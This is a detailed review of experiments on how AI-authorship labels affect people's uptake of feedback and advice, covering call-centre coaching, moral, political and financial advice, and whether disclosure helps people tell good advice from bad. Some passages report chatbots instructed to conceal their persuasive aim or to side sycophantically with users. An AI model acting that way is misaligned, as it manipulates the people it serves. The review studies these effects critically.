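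Every day, each employee received an email with extracts from the previous day's calls. It highlighted mistakes, such as vague information or an aggressive tone, and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or one of six experienced managers prepared the feedback, in both cases from five calls per employee. The company randomised the true author and, separately, the author named in the email, which was either a manager in the quality control department or that department's AI feedback system. The managers didn't know which author the email would name, so they had no reason to put less effort into feedback that would be labelled as the AI's.

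| Average collected per day, in local currency | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| The AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Employees received feedback written by either an AI or a manager, and the label naming its author was sometimes false. Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9 percent more than those who received a manager's, averaged over the two labels. Employees who were told their feedback came from AI collected 5.4 percent less than those who were told it came from a manager, averaged over the two true authors. When the labels were true, employees who received the AI's feedback still collected 6.9 percent more than those who received a manager's.

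The raw averages slightly overstate the damage from the label, because the employees who received AI feedback under an AI label had already collected a little less than the others in the month before the experiment. Measured as improvement on that month, the label reduced daily collections by 506 when the AI wrote the feedback and by 530 when managers did, so the harm was about the same in both cases. In Tong and colleagues' adjusted model, the loss is just under 5 percent. By their rough calculation, disclosure cancels 43 to 48 percent of the value of the AI's feedback, but the improvement figures imply a little over a third.

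Money collected is a result of uptake and of much else besides. A closer measure is the number of mistakes that the feedback pointed out in the first week and no longer found in the fourth:

| Mistakes corrected per employee | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote the feedback | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| The AI wrote the feedback | 18.4 | 14.1 |

The rows aren't comparable, because the AI identified more than twice as many mistakes as the managers did, which left more to correct. But within each row, the same kind of reviewer counted the mistakes and only the label differed. Employees corrected 16 percent fewer mistakes under the AI label when a manager had written the feedback, and 23 percent fewer when the AI had. This is about the most direct evidence available that an AI label makes people act less on feedback.

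Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with the 282 students. The loss in collections was about 0.38 standard deviations of the employees' earlier performance, and the student experiment had nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect that large. The difference in situations could matter more, since the students responded to one message in an online study, while the employees received feedback every working day for a month on a job they could lose.

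However, the experiment tested only feedback on debt collection, which has approved scripts and a clear measure of success. These make it easy for an AI to spot errors and suggest corrections. Tong and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to feedback that calls for more judgment, such as a conversation about promotion.

### Trust and fear of replacement

In a survey after the month ended, employees who had seen the AI label rated their trust in the quality of the feedback 0.8 points lower and the risk that AI would replace them 2.5 points higher. Tong and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The results were consistent with the label lowering trust and raising fear of being replaced, which leads employees to learn less from the feedback and therefore collect less money.

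That sequence is plausible, but the company randomised only the true author and the label, not trust or fear. An employee who was struggling for other reasons might correct few mistakes, collect little, blame the feedback and worry about being replaced. The survey came after the month's work, so poor results may have caused some of the distrust. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on mediators is only suggestive for this reason. To test the role of fear, a company could promise a random half of its staff that the AI wouldn't replace them and see whether the label then did less harm.

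The survey also found that employees whose feedback actually came from the AI trusted its quality more than those whose feedback came from a manager, by 4.7 points. That is about six times the drop in trust caused by the AI label. Employees seem to have recognised good feedback when they read it, though the label made them somewhat more doubtful. This complicates the contradiction Tong and colleagues point to between the AI's better feedback and employees' lower trust in it.

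Fear of replacement has no clear counterpart in the experiments on forecasts or medical advice. A patient may doubt an AI's diagnosis, but the AI doesn't threaten the patient's job. Tong and colleagues treat the fear as a misperception, since the company was using the AI to help its staff. But they also cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI systems to replace human agents, so a new employee on probation had some reason to worry. If fear is an important reason employees act less on AI feedback, better evidence of the AI's accuracy won't solve the problem and could make it worse.

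### Newer and longer-serving employees

The loss from the AI label seemed to fall on the newest employees. It was 766 a day among those with less than two months at the company and 826 among those with two to three months. The researchers detected no loss among those with four months or more. They suggest that longer-serving employees feel safer because of the relationships they have built.

The evidence for this softening is weak. The longest-serving group, with six months or more, must have been small, and failing to detect a loss in a small group doesn't show that there was none. Average tenure was 3.2 months with a standard deviation of 1.3, so at most about 50 of the 265 employees could have been there that long, and probably far fewer. The comparison also didn't control for who had really written the feedback, a difference worth about 1,400 a day, and this added a lot of noise. Because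 call centres lose staff quickly, people who stay for half a year may also differ from newcomers in other ways, as Tong and colleagues caution.

They propose that companies consider giving AI feedback to experienced staff and human feedback to novices. Their figures give little support for giving novices human feedback. If novices gained as much from the AI's content as everyone else (about 1,420 a day), they would have been about 600 a day better off with feedback labelled as AI than with a manager's, even after the largest loss from the label.

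### Feedback from a manager who uses AI

Most managers who use AI for feedback will write some of it themselves, so a truthful label would have to describe a mixture. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine an excerpt from a performance review that praised them for meeting deadlines and advised them to pay more attention to joint discussions. The excerpt was always the same, but the study used four different descriptions of how the supervisor produced feedback.

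| Average response (1–7) | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Expected effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 |
| Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |

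The averages are in the same order on every row. Employees responded significantly better when a supervisor wrote the feedback and had an AI refine it than when the supervisor passed on an AI's text unchanged. Supervisor approval of the AI's text also helped, but mainly on measures of the relationship. Its apparent benefit for willingness to correct the mistake, 5.18 against 4.43, wasn't statistically significant. The differences between the two mixed forms weren't significant either, though with only 44 and 50 people in these groups, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. For the same reason, the lack of a significant gap between 6.02 and 5.56 doesn't show that refining feedback with AI is harmless.

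Perceived investment would explain this order well. Scores were lowest under the label describing a supervisor who gave the AI the whole task and didn't change a word, so readers may have been judging the supervisor as much as the AI. The largest drop was in the likelihood of asking the supervisor for help, which has little to do with whether the feedback is correct. In the call centre, by contrast, the human label attributed the feedback to an anonymous manager in another department, so employees had less of a personal relationship to lose. Perceived investment would also fit the medical experiment by Reis and colleagues, in which naming a doctor alongside the AI didn't raise ratings of empathy or reliability.

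Marót and colleagues also measured general anxiety about AI, including the fear of losing work to it. More anxious people expected to dwell on the feedback for longer, but anxiety was unrelated to every other response, including willingness to correct the mistake. This contrasts with the call-centre survey, in which the AI label greatly increased the fear of replacement. Nobody's job was at risk in the imaginary review, which probably explains the difference and is a reason not to rely on the study for how fear affects people at work.

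All of these responses are stated intentions. Only 64 percent of participants correctly identified how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and the differences were larger among those who did. But people who have just read a prominent description of AI use may guess what the researchers are studying. Marót and colleagues warn that the differences may be larger than they would be in a real workplace.

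When a teaching assistant in the Michigan course adopted the tool's suggestion, an accurate label would have said that an AI drafted the comment and the assistant approved it. That was the less popular of the two mixtures in the Hungarian study. Such comments helped students make better revisions when they appeared under the assistant's name, but it is still unknown whether students would also have revised better with the accurate label attached. What people say about an imaginary performance review is weak evidence either way.

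## Does an AI label weaken moral, personal, financial or political advice?

An AI label usually does little to weaken advice on these subjects. People sometimes rate a moral answer or a political article lower when they know an AI wrote it, but in most experiments it changes their views or behaviour about as much as it would without the label. The main exception is an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, in which people changed their minds more when they thought they were arguing with a human. Telling people what an AI is trying to achieve has a much larger effect than telling them it is an AI.

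### Choosing between an AI and an ethicist

The pooled studies found that people accept AI less readily for tasks that involve moral judgment, so moral advice ought to be a hard case. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4 answered the same letters, with one of Appiah's replies as a style example. In a pilot, 187 people, including clergy and academics, judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Those who rated the answers one at a time found the two sources about equally useful, and those who compared them preferred GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time.

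The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups, each of whom read five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What the researchers asked | Answers that favoured the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with their sources | Which answer is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without their sources | Which answer is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

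The rise from 27.4 to 46.8 percent may not be due only to people discovering how good the AI's advice was, because the researchers acknowledge that they also changed the question between those two groups. Someone might want a human adviser for their own troubles and still think the AI's answer was more useful to a stranger. Only the last two groups differ solely in whether the sources were named, so the effect of disclosure is the seven-point gap between them.

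Part of that gap probably comes from respect for the human. Participants also rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the published estimates imply that naming the sources raised the human's rating by about 0.24 points and lowered the AI's by about 0.15, though the AI's drop wasn't statistically significant. An AI label on a single answer, with no named expert beside it, might therefore do less harm than the gap suggests.

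Participants in this experiment judged what would be useful to somebody else and did not act on the advice themselves. They also saw both sources side by side, which tends to exaggerate aversion to AI.

### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues measured behaviour by asking 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. The reward rose from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six, although only one participant in ten received the money. The researchers couldn't catch any individual lying, but they could compare the average report with the 3.5 expected if everyone were honest. Before rolling, most participants read advice encouraging either honesty or lying. Its author was either another participant or GPT-J, an early open-source language model.

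People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them lied without encouragement. GPT-J's advice to lie raised the average to 4.61 among people who knew an AI had written it and to 4.59 among those who didn't know the source. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, and human-written advice had similar effects to the AI's.

The experiment would have detected a label that eliminated the advice's influence, but it could have missed a modest effect. The 95 percent confidence interval includes a reduction in reports of up to 0.24, two-fifths of what the advice added. Leib and colleagues had also told the uninformed group there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had written the advice. The label therefore turned a 50 percent chance into a certainty, which is a smaller change than learning that a supposed human adviser is an AI.

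The kind of advice may also explain why the label made so little difference. Participants who had read advice to lie thought lying was easier to justify, and they blamed an AI adviser for their report about as much as a human one. People looking for an excuse to lie may not care whether it comes from an AI or a human. People might care more about the source of advice that asks them to give something up, but the results for honest advice don't show whether they do, because that advice didn't change behaviour under any label.

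*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested moral advice with no money at stake. Participants considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by switching the trolley to another track or by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Everyone read an answer written by ChatGPT, for or against the sacrifice, that was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

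The answers influenced people under both names. In the version with the switch, the name made no detectable difference. In the version with the bridge, the advice seemed to have somewhat less influence under ChatGPT's name. That difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), which does not prove that the label had no effect. Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Eighty percent said that they would have reached the same judgment without it, but the judgments they thought they would have made still leaned toward whatever advice they had read.

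Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits, because the rest couldn't correctly recall both who had advised them and what the advice was. Excluding so many people can make the groups less comparable, but everyone who remained had noticed the label, which should have made its effect easier to find. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) describes two follow-up studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although neither had much influence on some decisions.

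### Political messages

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI-written messages raised support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by only 0.11 points between messages with an AI label and messages with no label. The confidence interval extends about two points either way, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

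Older participants were a partial exception, as the messages shifted their views about three points less under the AI label than under the human one. The researchers had chosen topics on which few people hold firm views, such as geoengineering and pay for college athletes, because a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise persuade people.

An AI label can make people rate a political article as less accurate without much changing their support for the policy it describes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their work. The article looked like a BBC News page, and half of the copies ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. Readers who saw the notice rated the article 0.16 points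 less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but their support for it was almost the same as other readers'.

The wording may explain why this label lowered perceived accuracy when the earlier one didn't, since "expert AI model" suggests quality and "ChatGPT" doesn't. Unfamiliarity with generative AI probably contributed too. Many Britons still knew little about it in mid-2024, and perceived accuracy fell less among people who had just read a short explanation of it.

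The finding about support is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, and everyone read some version of it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, there was no influence for the label to reduce. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is better evidence on this point because its messages clearly persuaded people.

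Labels on pictures do seem to change beliefs. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades partly by seeming to record a real event, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it, but an argument for a policy can be equally sound whoever wrote it. If this explanation is right, a label should weaken advice based on the adviser's own experience, such as "I left my husband and never regretted it", more than advice that gives reasons a reader can check.

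### Arguing with a supposed human

The author might matter more in a conversation, because people may feel judged by another person or patronised by a machine. Two experiments tested this with chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories, and their results conflict.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that they were chatting with either an AI or an "expert", but used the same language model for both groups. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups. However, not everyone in the "expert" group believed they were chatting with a human. In later comments, 45 percent of that group clearly described a human and 21 percent suspected an AI.

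Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and gave the supposed human a specific identity, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 when they thought it was a human. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less need to save face in front of a machine. Participants found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to think for themselves.

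The true difference is probably smaller than 5.9 points. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that their partner was human. Such suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and similar people remained in the AI group. The gap would shrink to about 4 points if the excluded people had responded like the AI group, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

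Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because health matters more to people personally, or because opinions of chatbots had worsened by the time of their study. Either explanation is possible. But both experiments compare an AI label with a false claim that the chatbot is human, so neither shows the effect of adding a label to an unlabelled chatbot.

### Financial advice and the style of its author

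Advice without a label still carries signs of who wrote it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, 285 US adults read advice for people facing financial decisions. The researchers wrote the advice in three styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style was structured around principles, and the online-community style was informal and drew on experience.

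Even without labels, readers rated the expert style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including trust and their intention to rely on the advice. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation.

Correct labels changed little. Their only significant effect on the AI-style advice was to raise its rating for fit by 0.40 standard deviations. Falsely crediting the advice to an expert or an online community raised the same rating by 0.42, so readers may have preferred advice with a named source to advice with none. The false labels also raised its overall quality rating by 0.42, but the correct label didn't. Neither kind of label significantly changed how willing people were to rely on the advice.

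A bank that hid its AI label would therefore gain little if its advice still read like the AI style in this experiment. But the researchers wrote that style to a specification, and a current chatbot can write in any of the three styles. The participants also judged advice for fictional people and made no financial decisions themselves, so the experiment can't show how a label affects what people do with their savings.

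### Quarrels and a chatbot that takes the user's side

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have more at stake, because the advice concerns their own behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 participants described a real conflict to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers, in standard deviations.

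| Banner above the chat | Moral trust in the AI | Perceived objectivity | Feeling of being in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI, not a human | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is an AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

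None of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant.

Even so, the paper's title overstates how certain it is that the warnings changed perceptions of the chatbot but not its influence. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and they couldn't do so for the feeling of being in the right under any of the three banners. The best estimates for the fuller warnings, reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 in that feeling, are also close to the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The warnings may have weakened the chatbot's influence by too little for even this large experiment to detect.

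"Repair" here means a stated intention. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves, but nobody checked whether they did. Participants in every group may also have known that they were talking to an AI, and the questions afterwards referred to "the AI chatbot".

### Hiding the author and hiding the aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. Nearly 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one.

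The researchers showed a second group a prominent AI label. They showed a third group the same label and explained the chatbot's purpose, stating the position it would argue for and quoting its instructions, including one to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in the third group, who read an account of the purpose and instructions behind the conversation. The label alone told people what they already knew, but the purpose and instructions were new to them. People who read the account argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. Because the account contained several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which one people reacted to. The account may also have revealed the purpose of the study, and some participants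 may have resisted because they thought they were supposed to.

A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without revealing its instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

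These results reverse the pattern in the experiment on quarrels, where warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but had little detectable effect on its influence. In the political experiment, a warning halved the chatbot's influence but left general trust in generative AI almost unchanged. One likely reason is that the political chatbots argued against most people's existing views, so the warning gave participants a reason to resist when they were already inclined to. People have little reason to resist a chatbot that tells them they were right in a quarrel. The quarrel experiment also measured trust in the particular chatbot, while the political one measured trust in AI generally.

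Suspicion about motives can also make sound advice less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. The corrections were 28 percent less persuasive when people had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. These people wrote more and argued more, which helped them hold on to some of their misconceptions. A warning that reduces the influence of AI advice therefore doesn't necessarily help people follow it when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong.

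People can know that they are using an AI without knowing its aim. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation devoted to persuasion shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

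This result doesn't show that an AI becomes less persuasive when it hides its aim, because the two groups received very different amounts of argument. Basic income never came up in conversation for 40 percent of the secret group. When it did come up, the sentences that named it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. To isolate the effect of hiding the aim, researchers would have to keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

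The open conversation also shows that people can be persuaded even when they notice the attempt. They rated the chatbot in that conversation as much more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that discussed autumn, yet it changed many of their minds. A notice before the conversation may work better because people can then question each argument as it comes up.

Secrecy had a small drawback for the chatbot's operator. People in the secret group were slightly more likely to sense bias and an attempt to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using the chatbot. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

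Most experiments on political advice measure only opinions. Orchinik and Rand included a choice between two charities for a $100 donation in one of their experiments, but they combined it with four attitude questions in a single score. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured action separately, by recording whether people gave away a bonus or did a clicking task to raise money, and found that conversations with an AI had sizable effects on political behaviour. Repeating those conversations but telling a random half of participants the AI's aim would show whether disclosure changes what people do as well as what they think.

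## Does disclosure help people tell good advice from bad?

A plain AI label doesn't seem to help people tell good advice from bad, and in some experiments it made them slightly worse at it. Telling people how accurate the AI is helps more, mainly because it makes them less likely to follow advice from inaccurate AIs. This matters because following advice more often helps people only if the advice is good.

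Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. One way to measure it is to subtract the share of wrong advice that people follow from the share of right advice that they follow. A label improves people's judgment if it widens this gap. If a label only makes people follow advice less often, that could be an improvement or a loss.

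### What a fall in uptake costs

Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and people who see no label follow 70 percent of each kind. A blanket label, which puts the same notice on every piece, lowers both figures to 60 percent. A quality label marks 20 pieces as doubtful, 15 of which are wrong. People still follow 70 percent of the unmarked pieces but only 30 percent of the marked ones.

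| | Right advice followed, out of 80 | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 0 points |
| Blanket label | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 0 points |
| Quality label | 54 (68%) | 8 (40%) | 28 points |

The blanket label prevents 2 wrong actions but also 8 right ones, so it does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong action is more than four times the benefit of a right one. That may be true of advice on drug doses, but it probably isn't true of advice on which phone to buy. The quality label prevents 6 wrong actions and 2 right ones, so it does more good than harm as long as the harm from a wrong action is more than a third of the benefit of a right one.

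The break-even figure is four because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one. Whenever a label lowers the uptake of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the break-even figure is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 1 for an AI that is right half of the time and 19 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. A blanket label that made sense for a poor chatbot could therefore do harm on a better one, even if readers responded to it in the same way.

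### Guidance that was right half of the time

The people in the example follow right and wrong advice equally often until they see a quality label. Real people usually know something about the question, so their answers match right advice more often than wrong advice even if they ignore the advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 photographs showed real or computer-generated faces. Each photograph came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the predictions were wrong.

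Participants agreed with 76 percent of the right predictions and 43 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of about 33 points. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, but the figures don't support this. In an earlier experiment, people without guidance classified such faces correctly about 67 percent of the time. Someone that skilled who ignored the predictions would still agree with 67 percent of the right ones and 33 percent of the wrong ones, which is nearly the same gap. The guidance raised agreement by 9 or 10 points whether it was right or wrong, and it didn't make people more accurate overall.

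Naming an AI as the source made no significant difference to how often people followed the predictions, whether right or wrong. But Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who thought the predictions came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Among people who thought the predictions came from humans, trust in other people made no such difference. An AI label may therefore impair judgment most in people who already like AI, although these attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between people could explain the result.

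### The same notice on true and false claims

Experiments on news and health information have found no sign that a blanket label improves readers' judgment by prompting them to check what they read. If it did, they would reject more false claims and keep believing most true ones.

*Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans* (Ma, Huang and Dennis, 2024) reports two experiments in which social media news stories carried a label saying who had recommended them. People believed true stories less when the label named an AI, but their belief in fake stories hardly changed. An expert's recommendation raised belief in true stories and had no effect on belief in fake ones. The AI label also weakened the link between believing a story and liking, sharing or commenting on it. The labels named who recommended a story, not who wrote it, so the experiments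 are only indirect evidence about authorship.

In an experiment in China, researchers had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease, four of them accurate and four based on known rumours. They showed the posts to 433 people and randomly added a red notice to some, saying that an AI had generated the text. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

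The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation less believable. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that earlier readers found credible and false posts that they found unconvincing, so extra doubt would push both sets of ratings toward the middle of the scale. Either way, readers were worse at telling true from false when they saw the notice. The experiment used only eight posts and measured only ratings.

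### Trusting an AI too much

People who support a cautionary label might reply that some loss of trust in good advice is acceptable because people trust AI too readily. There is some evidence that they do. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, also answer questions that people had sent to doctors on a medical website. Four doctors then sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate groups.

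About 100 members of the public imagined they were the patient and read answers from doctors and an AI without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, their tendency to follow the advice averaged 4.00 for the AI's accurate answers, 3.85 for its inaccurate answers and 3.68 for the doctors' answers. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the lay readers showed almost no ability to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

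Honestly labeling the AI's answers didn't help people tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones. When the team told another 100 people who had supposedly written the answers, they trusted the AI's accurate answers less under an AI label than under a doctor label, but the researchers detected no such difference for the inaccurate ones. This resembles the result for true and fake news. Each person saw only one of three labels, so the groups were small, and the study could have missed a modest effect on the inaccurate answers.

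The answers labeled inaccurate may also have been better than that label suggests. An answer could get the label if most of the four doctors said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. These doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors who judged the AI's and the human doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. The doctors who set the standard may therefore have been too suspicious of the AI's answers, which would make the public's trust look more excessive than it was.

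Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, describe an early version of an experiment on decisions about money. A player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the sum triples, and the partner either keeps all of it or returns half. Handing it over therefore pays off, on average, only if the partner returns half more than two times out of three. Before deciding, the player gets advice based on the partner's past choices, supposedly from an AI or a human expert.

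Klingbeil and colleagues published results from such a game in 2024. Voorter (2026) reports in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* that players followed ChatGPT's advice more often than a human's, even when it went against their own judgment, and preferred it to an expert's. If that is right, disclosing that advice comes from an AI could make people more likely to follow bad advice, which a cautionary notice is meant to prevent.

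The finding needs more support. Voorter ran a simplified version of the game with 71 people, nearly all young students, and found no difference between advice labelled as ChatGPT's and advice labelled as another participant's. It's also hard to say when following advice in this game is a mistake. Schreck and colleagues planned to count it as overtrust when people follow advice that seems wrong to them, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict what a partner will do. If a player's own hunch is no better than a guess, the player loses little by following the advice instead.

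### Stating how good the AI is

If people follow AI advice too readily because they overestimate the AI, telling them how often it is right should help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 Americans, all of whom knew that the adviser was an AI. They read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on 20, 40 or 60 percent of the transcripts, and only some participants were told the figure.

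| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI, accuracy stated | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | No change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When participants didn't know an AI's accuracy, they switched to the worst AI nearly as often as to the best. They expected an AI to be right about 60 percent of the time, regardless of its actual accuracy. Disclosing the true accuracy widened the gap in switching from 3 points to 9 because participants used the poor AIs less.

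The benefit to people's accuracy is less certain. With the worst AI, participants who knew the figure finished at 25 percent accuracy, about the same as the 26 percent for those who didn't. But the group that knew the figure happened to be about six points less accurate before seeing any AI guesses, so they had fewer right answers to lose by switching. The drop in the switching rate, from 22 to 14 percent, is firmer evidence that the figure helped.

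Telling people how accurate the best AI was didn't make them use it more, although they should have. On those transcripts, participants were right 37 percent of the time by themselves, and their final guesses were right 46 to 48 percent of the time. Copying every AI guess would have raised that to 60 percent. They probably didn't use the AI more because they thought their own guesses also had about a 60 percent chance of being right.

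In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants faced 30 decisions about loans, hotel reviews and skin lesions. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AIs, some of which were poor. One group saw each AI's accuracy score, which identified two-thirds of the poor ones. The other third had high scores but didn't work well in practice because they had learned from low-quality data.

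The scores changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they used one. Participants who saw the scores picked fewer poor systems. They also earned more from correct decisions when three or six of the ten systems were poor, but not significantly more when nine were. A smaller group of 30 people also saw a score for data quality, which let them identify the one good system among nine poor ones. Although they knew its accuracy was 90 percent, they used it for only 58 percent of their decisions.

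Part of that reluctance probably comes from having to hand over the whole decision, which also put people off in the early forecasting experiments. But the result also shows that quality labels can steer people away from bad advice without persuading them to take enough of the good advice. And a test score is only a useful guide if the AI does about as well on the questions people bring to it as it did on the test.

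An authorship label can help people roughly judge the quality of advice if they know which source is better. In Fu and Hanaki (2024), *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, and then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student. They gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates, which were more accurate, so their answers improved more when the advice came from ChatGPT. Knowing the source would have misled the same students if ChatGPT had been bad at the task.

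### The form of the answer

The AI's accuracy figure is the same for all its answers, so it can't show which ones are wrong, but the content of an answer might. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

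The table compares cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right with cases where both were wrong. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| Form of the AI's answer | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 30.6% | 60 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% | 8 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 60 points |

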